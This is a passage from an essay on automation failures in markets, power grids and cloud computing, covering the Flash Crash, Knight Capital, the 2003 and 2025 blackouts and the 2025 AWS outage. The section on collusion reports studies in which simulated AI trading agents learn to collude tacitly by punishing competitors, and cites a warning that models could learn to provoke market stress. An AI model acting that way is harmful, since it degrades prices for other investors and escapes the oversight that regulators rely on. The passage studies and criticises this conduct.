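### The dispute over causes

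*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined whether high-frequency traders, the obvious suspects, traded differently during the crash. From more than 15,000 E-mini accounts, it identified as high-frequency traders the 16 most active of those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. The statistical relationship between these accounts' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

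This does not entirely clear the firms. Shortly before the halt, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. Their usual strategy involved trading just ahead of price movements, which cost slower traders money on ordinary days too. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the market could crash without these firms malfunctioning or changing their behaviour. Someone inspecting the 16 accounts that afternoon might have seen nothing unusual in their trading.

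US prosecutors later blamed a person as well, the London trader Navinder Sarao. He had been spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders and planning to cancel them before they go through. According to the CFTC, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to one year's home detention and that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

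In another paper with the main title *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of waiting orders and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. The regulators' explanation, a large and clumsy sale in an already nervous market, fitted the data. But they also found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had become increasingly out of date during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data, but the delay may equally have been caused by the rush of trading.

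Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggested that the usual trading between the futures and share markets had broken down, so the fund had to rely on buyers in one market. But Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. The trading records list what each account did but don't include the programs behind the trades, and researchers can't test what would have happened that afternoon without a particular trader.

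### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The cause of Knight Capital's accident on 1 August 2012 is much clearer. The firm handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old code's activation switch. A technician missed one of the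 eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the new orders activated the old code on the eighth server, which did not register that the orders had been filled and kept trading. SMARS sent out millions of smaller orders to fill 212 customer orders, and made over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

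From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them as they came in. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but it was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen lagged when volume was high, raised no alarm and did not show the account's $2 million limit.

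The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which left Power Peg running on all eight.

Trading speed explains the size of the loss, but 45 minutes is long enough for someone to disconnect a system. The staff were trying to understand the fault, as Wiener would have predicted, when they mainly needed to know that it was time to switch the system off. They had no written procedure for deciding when to do that. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, but it fixed only that system and did not consider what might happen if another one went wrong.

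The drift argument holds that turning the machines off eventually becomes too damaging for people to do it. Knight's case was different, because turning SMARS off would have disappointed some customers for a day, while leaving it on lost the firm more money than it could afford.

### Price swings shorter than a second

Some price movements are over before anyone can react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that machines create a different kind of market at these speeds. They set out the evidence in an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

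Johnson and colleagues then found that the sizes of the events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in market data in which large movements are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The pattern broke down when they included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in trouble, so they interpreted the break as the point where events become too fast for people and only machines are trading.

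Their explanation was crowding. In their model, traders choose from a limited list of strategies, and the list is short because very fast programs have to be simple. With many more traders than strategies, large groups end up making the same trade at once by accident. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, N, rather than roughly with √N as in a diverse market. With 100 times as many traders, swings would be 100 times as large in the crowded market but only about 10 times as large in the diverse one.

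The count is solid, but the explanation is less certain because the data did not identify who was trading and the model leaves out a great deal about real markets. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges, particularly a type of order that sweeps across several exchanges at once. In at least 60% of the events studied in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018), a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change, and a person could have placed that order.

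More recent data point the same way. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded stocks a year and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a frenzy of buying that January. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause of such events was a momentary shortage of waiting orders, which any kind of trader can create by cancelling some. People are too slow to stop these events, almost by definition, but that does not mean interactions among machines cause them.

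### Halts and limits set in advance

Since people cannot intervene within a second, exchanges and regulators decide beforehand what should happen. A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. The one that halted the E-mini in 2010 took effect when a chain of automatic sales was about to push the price outside a range of six index points in either direction. During the five-second halt, traders could place and cancel orders but no trades went through, and an auction then set a new starting price. A later CME safeguard also responds to how fast prices move. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains that this safeguard can pause a whole group of related futures and their options when the leading contract moves too far within a set time.

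The five-second halt is the best-known success of this approach. It gave buyers a chance to return, and its timing suggests that it helped. But the late-data labels followed soon after, and Aldrich and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. The halt also applied only to futures, which is partly why some shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes.

US regulators afterwards added pauses for individual stocks and tightened the thresholds for stopping the whole market. On 24 August 2015 the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts in fewer than 500 stocks and funds, and made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth. The market-wide halts worked more smoothly in March 2020, when a 7% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. They did not stop prices from falling further, and should not have, because investors were responding to the pandemic.

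China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day, and again three days later, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading. Investors seem to have hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. The regulator suspended the scheme that night.

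Pre-trade limits reject a firm's orders before they reach the market. The SEC had required brokers to have them since 2011. In 2013 it announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). One of Knight's limits capped the price of an order, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. None of the limits compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in, and none stopped the firm from trading more than it could afford. Either check could have ended the incident early without anyone having to understand Power Peg.

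Halts work well against a temporary shortage of buyers, and pre-trade limits work well against a single firm's runaway system, provided the firm has installed them. Neither helps if prices are slightly wrong all the time.

### Collusion without an agreement

Recent research on AI trading raises that possibility. Older trading programs carried out people's decisions, but newer ones use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring higher rewards. Economists had already found that pricing algorithms of this kind, competing in a simulated market, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs.

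Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their algorithms traded for profit on private information about an asset. Heavy trading reveals this kind of information through the price, so competing traders reduce one another's profits. The algorithms learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they should have under competition. Prices then reflected less of the private information, and other investors found it harder to trade.

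They reached this result in two ways. In calm markets where many investors paid little attention to information, the algorithms learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that somebody was trading too heavily, and responded by trading heavily themselves. In other conditions, the cause was closer to a learning error. An algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck might stop making such trades, even though they were profitable on average. If all the algorithms learned in the same flawed way, they all traded too cautiously.

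Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues reported no agreement, communication or intent. The objection fits ordinary usage, and competition law is also mostly about agreements. It is a strong objection to calling the second mechanism collusion, since algorithms that merely trade cautiously are not enforcing anything. It is weaker against the first, where punishment keeps profits high, though other investors are worse off under both.

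Two papers from October 2026 try to separate these cases. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) considers trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers usually measure collusion on a scale from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for the profits of a cartel. The paper argues that a high score does not prove collusion, which depends on how the agents would respond if one of them started competing. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar test to programs selling the same asset at the same time, a task much like the mutual fund's in 2010.

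Regulators may not be able to tell from price records alone how an algorithm would have reacted to something that never happened. To find out, they would need to run the firms' algorithms in a simulation and make one of them deviate. They might also need to look beyond finance. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of tacit collusion among simulated power sellers, especially where limited network capacity restricted competition. It describes its results as an alarm bell rather than proof. That is a reasonable description of all these experiments, because real markets have more participants, changing rules and rivals who can profit from spotting a timid competitor.

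Central banks and financial regulators have worried more about AI systems making the same mistake. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of similar models and data could make firms' trading more alike, and that many firms might come to depend on a few suppliers. The Bank of England said in April 2025 that trading models could also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Neither warning was a finding about past crashes.

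Similarity between trading programs is a concern because similar programs can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 programs each have a 1% chance of making a certain bad trade on a given day. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more make it on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all run the same model on the same data, all 100 make it on one day in a hundred, on average. Each program is equally reliable in both cases, so a firm that tests only its own will not see the difference. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, likewise argues that market rules that cope with random traders may fail when traders' errors are correlated.

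### Would an AI supervisor help?

A fast enough AI could watch every exchange at once and see connections that people miss. In 2010 it might have noticed that the E-mini's volume came largely from firms trading with one another, and slowed the mutual fund's program down. That example is the strongest argument for such a supervisor, because no single exchange or firm saw the whole market. At Knight the AI would have added little, because a basic comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have been enough.

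How much danger an AI supervisor would add depends on what it is allowed to do. Johnson and colleagues proposed calming very fast price swings by adding agents that trade against the crowd. In their model, agents with random strategies could reduce the swings by a factor of up to √2, and agents designed to oppose the most popular strategies could reduce them about tenfold. But the second method requires knowing which strategies are popular. In a real market, other firms would also try to predict the supervisor's trades and trade ahead of them. A supervisor that trades would itself be another fast participant, and it would need more money than most to take the other side of something like a $4.1 billion sale.

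An AI supervisor that can only pause or slow orders is safer, but it still carries risks. If traders can guess when it will act, they may rush to sell first, as investors apparently did in China. If it runs on the same model as the firms it supervises, it may make the same mistakes and fail to detect them. It would also be difficult to test, because serious crashes are rare and traders would change their behaviour once it was in place.

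A capable AI is probably best used away from the live market, to search records for signs of collusion and simulate how firms' programs would behave together. If regulators also let it slow orders during trading, they should decide in advance how much it may slow them. The simple trading halts and spending limits should stay outside its control, since they may be needed when it makes a mistake.

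## Electricity grids: automatic protection, human operators and AI in the control room

Unlike a stock exchange, which can halt trading for five seconds while buyers return, a power grid cannot pause. Electricity has to come from a generator, or a store such as a battery, at the moment people use it. Engineers have therefore long left the fastest decisions to automatic devices, which act before anyone in the control room knows something is wrong. Operators make the slower decisions, and utilities and researchers are mainly trying out AI on these.

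### The first two seconds

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators on the same grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency. If customers draw more power than the generators produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the frequency rises. Measuring the frequency at any power station therefore shows whether supply matches demand across the whole grid, without any message from elsewhere.

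When a large plant suddenly disconnects, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

ΔP·f₀ / (2·H·S).

Here ΔP is the power lost, f₀ is the normal frequency, and S is the total capacity of the spinning generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply that capacity. Suppose a 30 GW system running at 50 Hz loses 3 GW, and H is 4 seconds. The rate is then

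3 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.6 Hz per second.

The formula follows from the energy in the rotors. They hold 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds, and a 3 GW shortfall drains 2.5% of that per second. Because the energy is proportional to the square of the speed, the speed falls by half that percentage, or 1.25% per second. On a 50 Hz grid, that is 0.625 Hz per second.

At this rate the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, automatic relays must start cutting off customers at that frequency to save the rest of the grid. An operator could not telephone a power station in that time. The formula gives only the initial rate, and in practice the fall slows as other controls respond. The same loss on a system ten times as large would lower the frequency by only about 0.06 Hz per second, which is one reason countries connect their grids.

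| Time after a fault | Response | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Rotors give up stored energy | Physics |
| Fractions of a second | Relays disconnect faulty lines and endangered plants | Settings that engineers chose beforehand |
| Up to about 30 seconds | Power stations and batteries change their output | Automatic controllers on site |
| Up to several minutes | Central software adjusts plants to restore the frequency | Targets and schedules that operators set |
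| Minutes to hours | Plants start up, lines switch in or out, exports change | Operators |

Operators also prepare for faults by keeping reserve plants ready and using software to check whether the grid could survive the loss of any one line or generator. Society has depended on the automatic layers for decades and could not switch them off, so premise 4 of the drift argument is true of grids. But engineers can read, test and change a relay's settings, so this dependence has not by itself caused people to lose control.

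### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the outage's origin to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Operators there had nearly two hours to act, but for most of that time they did not know they needed to.

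Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up, and operators received no further alarms. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the company's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

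FirstEnergy's operators had plenty of clues that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's system had no record of it. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The operators still had access to valid measurements for much of the afternoon, but they assumed that no alarms meant nothing had changed, and discounted callers who told them otherwise.

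From 15:05, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines in under an hour, as lines touched trees and disconnected. At 15:42 the operators and computer staff first discussed the alarm failure. They considered a full restart, the only fix, but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state. The operators still depended on the parts of the system that worked, and a restart would have left them with even less information until it finished. The loss of another line at 16:05:57 set off the main cascade, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands.

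The Task Force explains that nobody can watch and understand everything happening on a power system at once, so operators rely on alarms to pick out what needs attention. FirstEnergy used software for this but had no alarm to warn operators when that software failed. Bainbridge had described this weakness twenty years earlier. A simple remedy is a separate program that checks every minute whether the alarm system still responds.

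The Task Force also listed FirstEnergy's inadequate understanding of its own system among the causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that set the industry's then voluntary reliability standards, attributed the blackout to failures by people and organisations rather than to a failed alarm processor or a tree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the disaster by disconnecting only part of its system around Cleveland, but an operator who believes the grid is running normally is unlikely to cut power to part of a city deliberately.

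### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout involved voltage, which varies from place to place on a grid, whereas frequency is nearly the same everywhere. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they carry little current. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

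Half an hour before the collapse, power started to swing back and forth across the grid, first at 0.63 Hz and later at 0.2 Hz. Operators reduced exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched in 11 lines in Spain. These measures calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because they left the lines more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it was low during the swings.

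*28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarises the final report of a 49-member panel from European grid operators and regulators. The panel found no single cause. One important factor was that many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when they produced less power, they also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high.

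Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, the output of large plants of this type fell by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, worked out the effect for a typical ratio, in which a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power (MVAr) for each megawatt it produces. The grid would have lost

500 × 0.2 = 100 MVAr

of absorption. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed 355 MW of generation and another 165 MVAr of absorption. That pushed the voltage up for other plants. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within about two seconds. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were out.

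At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and the decisive problem was that they did not have time. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts automatically to the voltage could have helped.

Faster operators might still have missed the danger. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, below the normal upper limit of 420 in most of Europe. Protective relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be higher and the control room may not see it. pv magazine reported that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed from generators and what they were getting. Rooftop solar systems were also largely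 invisible to them.

Existing automation contributed to Spain's blackout, so a lack of automation can't fully explain it. Automatic relays disconnected the plants, and some were set to act at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Each relay protected its own equipment, but their combined effect was to bring down the grid. The emergency scheme that cuts off customers was also automatic. It worked as designed, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Cutting demand helps with that problem but tends to raise the voltage.

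Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of spinning generators, in which case the frequency formula would be central to explaining it. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, denied this and said that conventional power stations had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in the answer, but the panel's simulations support its denial, since more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the European grid. The panel also found that several large generators had absorbed too little reactive power. It criticised the manual switching of reactors too, as well as Spain's unusually high voltage limits, which left little margin between normal operation and automatic disconnection.

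Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Operators tried and failed to restart several regions from local power stations, so they brought in power from neighbouring areas. Some generators designed to start without outside power had difficulty doing so, and voice communications failed at some companies. The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years, and telephones that work for 24 hours without the public network.

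### What AI does on grids in 2026

Most reported uses of AI in the power sector don't involve direct control of the grid. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasts of demand and weather, the coordination of small generators, and programs that pay customers to use less electricity at busy times. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone images for managing vegetation, which might have helped in Ohio in 2003, when power lines touched overgrown trees. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment that may fail.

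Connection studies are a more ambitious use of AI. Before a power station or data centre joins the grid, engineers simulate whether it would overload lines or push voltages outside safe limits. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room for large new customers in New York, and *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) applies AI agents to the studies themselves. These studies suit AI fairly well because engineers can check its answers with ordinary simulation software before anything changes on the live grid.

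The US Department of Energy (DOE) is funding grid research through its Genesis Mission, which includes a challenge that aims to speed up grid decisions by 20 to 100 times. The grid work covers operations, connection studies and real-time support for operators, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The programme is at an early stage. In July 2026 DOE chose 278 projects across all fields, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Executive Gov reports a later award to Brookhaven National Laboratory for an AI model to help utilities plan and run the grid.

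In closed-loop control, a system measures the grid, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Grids use this widely, as the table above shows, but nearly always through conventional controllers with fixed rules. Software also places electricity market bids on behalf of many large batteries and operates them accordingly. None of the uses reported from New York involves a learned model that reconfigures the transmission grid by itself. Researchers have so far tested such models mostly in simulation.

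### Learning agents on simulated grids

Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The competing programs operate a simulated grid while demand changes, lines fail and power stations alter their output. If a program lets overloads spread, the grid collapses and the run ends.

The agent's main tool is changing how lines connect inside substations, which redirects the current. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many options for anyone to consider them all. If ten lines and other components meet at a substation and each can attach to either of two conductors, there are 2⁹ = 512 distinct arrangements. Two such substations together have 512², or about 262,000.

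Dorfer and colleagues, in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, to manage grid congestion. Their agent won the 2022 competition and reduced the average change in output required of power stations by 60%. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) takes up the AlphaZero approach again. But Lehna and colleagues (2023) improved a simpler agent that followed written rules and found that it performed about as well as one that used reinforcement learning. The learning agent's clear advantage was that it needed less computing time. If written rules give similar results, a utility has a good reason to prefer them, because its staff can read them.

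Other researchers have changed how the agents divide the work or added safety checks. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns one agent to each of 20 lines and adds a manager to coordinate them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) puts a safety filter between the agent and a grid of 59 lines, and tests it for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours of simulated time at the simulator's usual five minutes per step.

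These agents are therefore learning an operator's job, with minutes between decisions, and would not replace the relays. The simulated grids are also tiny. By 2003, operators were already using a model of the eastern North American grid with 55,000 lines and transformers. The simulator calculates a series of steady states, with overloaded lines as the main danger. An agent could get a perfect score without ever encountering a voltage cascade like Iberia's, which took less time than one of the simulator's five-minute steps.

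A high score in simulation could still be inadequate for a real grid. An agent that survived 99.9% of simulated days would cause a blackout about once every three years if it did equally well in practice. Ordinary protection and human operators would catch some of its mistakes, but researchers would have to test how well the agent works with them.

### The case for more automation

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and have no heavy rotor. If they replaced half of the spinning capacity in the earlier example, the frequency would initially fall twice as fast, at 1.25 Hz per second, and would reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. The number of machines also grows. Operators can telephone the ten 300 MW power stations needed to supply 3 GW, but supplying the same power from 5 kW rooftop systems would take 600,000 of them, too many to telephone.

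Batteries can make up for much of the lost inertia if they act automatically, since nobody could approve each battery's actions in time. Suppose they supply 2 GW half a second after the fault in the original example. By then the frequency has fallen to about 49.7 Hz, and the remaining 1 GW shortfall lowers it by only about 0.2 Hz per second. The frequency would reach 49 Hz nearly four seconds after the fault instead of 1.6, which gives power stations more time to respond.

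The Iberian panel likewise recommended more automation, with shunt reactors switching automatically and generators responding to the voltage wherever possible. Little of this requires AI. These are well-understood controls that engineers can test one at a time, and ENTSO-E described the solutions as already technically feasible.

Automation can also give operators more warning. Albustami and Taha designed a tool that takes the current state of the grid and calculates which event could make a plant disconnect, whether others would follow, and what fast adjustment would prevent it. On simulated grids, including a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time it examined. It uses equations for the network rather than a trained model, so engineers can check its assumptions. If operators had had a tool like this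 in April 2025, and the data it needs, they might have spent the half hour before the blackout dealing with the voltage as well as the swings.

Automatic devices that behave alike can also fail together, as similar trading programs can. Data from two manufacturers showed rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage on the main grid rose. A setting that a manufacturer has copied into 100,000 household systems matters as much to the grid as the settings of a large power station, but operators may not know what it is.

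### Dependence and the cost of reversing course

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, called this an audit, though it began as a request for information. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted standards. The commission's concerns include false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittleness. After the initial report, utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

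An inventory is a sensible start, because regulators cannot oversee systems they don't know about. But a list of uses gives a customer-service chatbot and a program that predicts power cuts the same kind of entry. It would be more useful if each entry also recorded what staff would do if the system suddenly stopped, and when they last tried this.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 3 December, that utilities and governments should start now to apply established methods for making technology resilient, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes impractical or too expensive. They write that AI is becoming essential to running energy, transport and communications networks, while AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving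 people fewer chances to intervene in real time or go back to the old arrangement. They had earlier warned about dependence on a few cloud companies, and see later cloud outages as confirming that warning.

They compare the adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that persist today. The comparison is a good one because utilities became vulnerable to foreign hackers without ever deciding to. Each connection was convenient, and by the time the risk was clear, disconnecting everything would have been very expensive. The comparison is less useful for judging how likely AI is to fail, and most AI now in use on grids would be fairly easy to do without. A utility that lost its AI demand forecasts could keep the power on by using an older method and holding more power stations in reserve, though this would cost money.

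A utility will find it harder to stop using AI once it depends on the extra capacity that AI provides. Suppose AI lets operators run lines closer to their limits, and the utility uses the extra capacity to connect several data centres. If it later has to withdraw the AI, it must disconnect the data centres, build new lines, which can take years, or run the grid closer to its limits than operators can manage on their own. The utility would face this problem even if its operators had kept all their skills, but after years of accepting a program's advice they will probably have lost some.

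The case for automation and the Carnegie report's warning are therefore compatible. Grids with many small generators need more automatic control in the first seconds after a fault, when operators could never act in time. The warning applies mainly to decisions that take minutes or hours, which people still make but could lose the ability to make. For those decisions, a utility can let AI advise operators but have them run some shifts without it. It can also promise customers only the capacity it can supply without the AI. Both precautions give up some of the savings, so utilities are unlikely to take them unless a regulator requires it.

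## Cloud computing and software: infrastructure that no one person understands

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. The largest provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions, and the most popular region is in northern Virginia. When part of that region failed on the night of 19 October 2025, the messaging service Signal went down for hours and Amazon's own music and video streaming stopped too, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Engineers can test most of a power grid's automatic devices one at a time, but a cloud service is harder to test because its programs depend on other teams' programs, which those teams keep changing.

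### How a database lost its address

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many AWS customers and much of AWS rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The addresses lead to machines called load balancers, which distribute incoming requests. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and machines constantly fail or join, so software keeps the records up to date.

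AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that do this. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to them. The Enactor puts the plan into the DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate parts of the region, so updates continue if one fails.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one after another, and when it has finished, it deletes plans much older than its own. This normally takes very little time, but that night one Enactor was unusually slow:

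1. The first Enactor checked its plan, started work and ran into long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these to every address, then began deleting old plans.
4. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This emptied the DNS record.

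From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in Virginia got no answer. The automation could not repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, which prevented all three copies of the Enactor from applying another plan.

Each step followed a sensible rule. AWS calls the cause a latent defect, and the design was faulty because an Enactor could act on a check long after its result had stopped being true. But testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the fault, which appeared only when two were running and one was very slow. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable, and they also made this failure possible. Perrow calls such unplanned effects between parts interactive complexity.

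Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DNS. By 1:15 a.m. they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They restored the DNS records by 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes.

Until then, customers could not open support cases either. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but the system that supplied account information returned invalid data, so the site locked legitimate customers out. The site could bypass that system only if it got no response.

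### Why recovery outlasted the repair

Engineers restored the records in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Recovering EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, took much of the remaining time. Its management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server, which it keeps by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual computers already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

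When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew the leases across its huge fleet. The requests timed out before it could finish them, so it queued more attempts and stopped making progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

To see how a queue can get stuck like this, suppose a manager handles 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and expired requests stay in the queue. If 20,000 requests arrive at once, the manager completes 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire, and the servers send new requests to replace them, which join the back of the queue. The manager needs 15 minutes to work through the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it keeps running at full capacity without completing any more requests in time. Emptying the queue and admitting 4,000 requests at a time would solve the problem in about 20 minutes.

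AWS's engineers did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this situation and were wary of making it worse. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management machines, which cleared the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28.

Then a backlog of network settings built up, so some new virtual computers started without working connections. An automatic health check tested computers before their settings had arrived, removed healthy equipment from service, and returned it when the next test succeeded. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching that was removing this capacity. Network settings were arriving on time again by 10:36, and engineers lifted the last limits on EC2 that afternoon.

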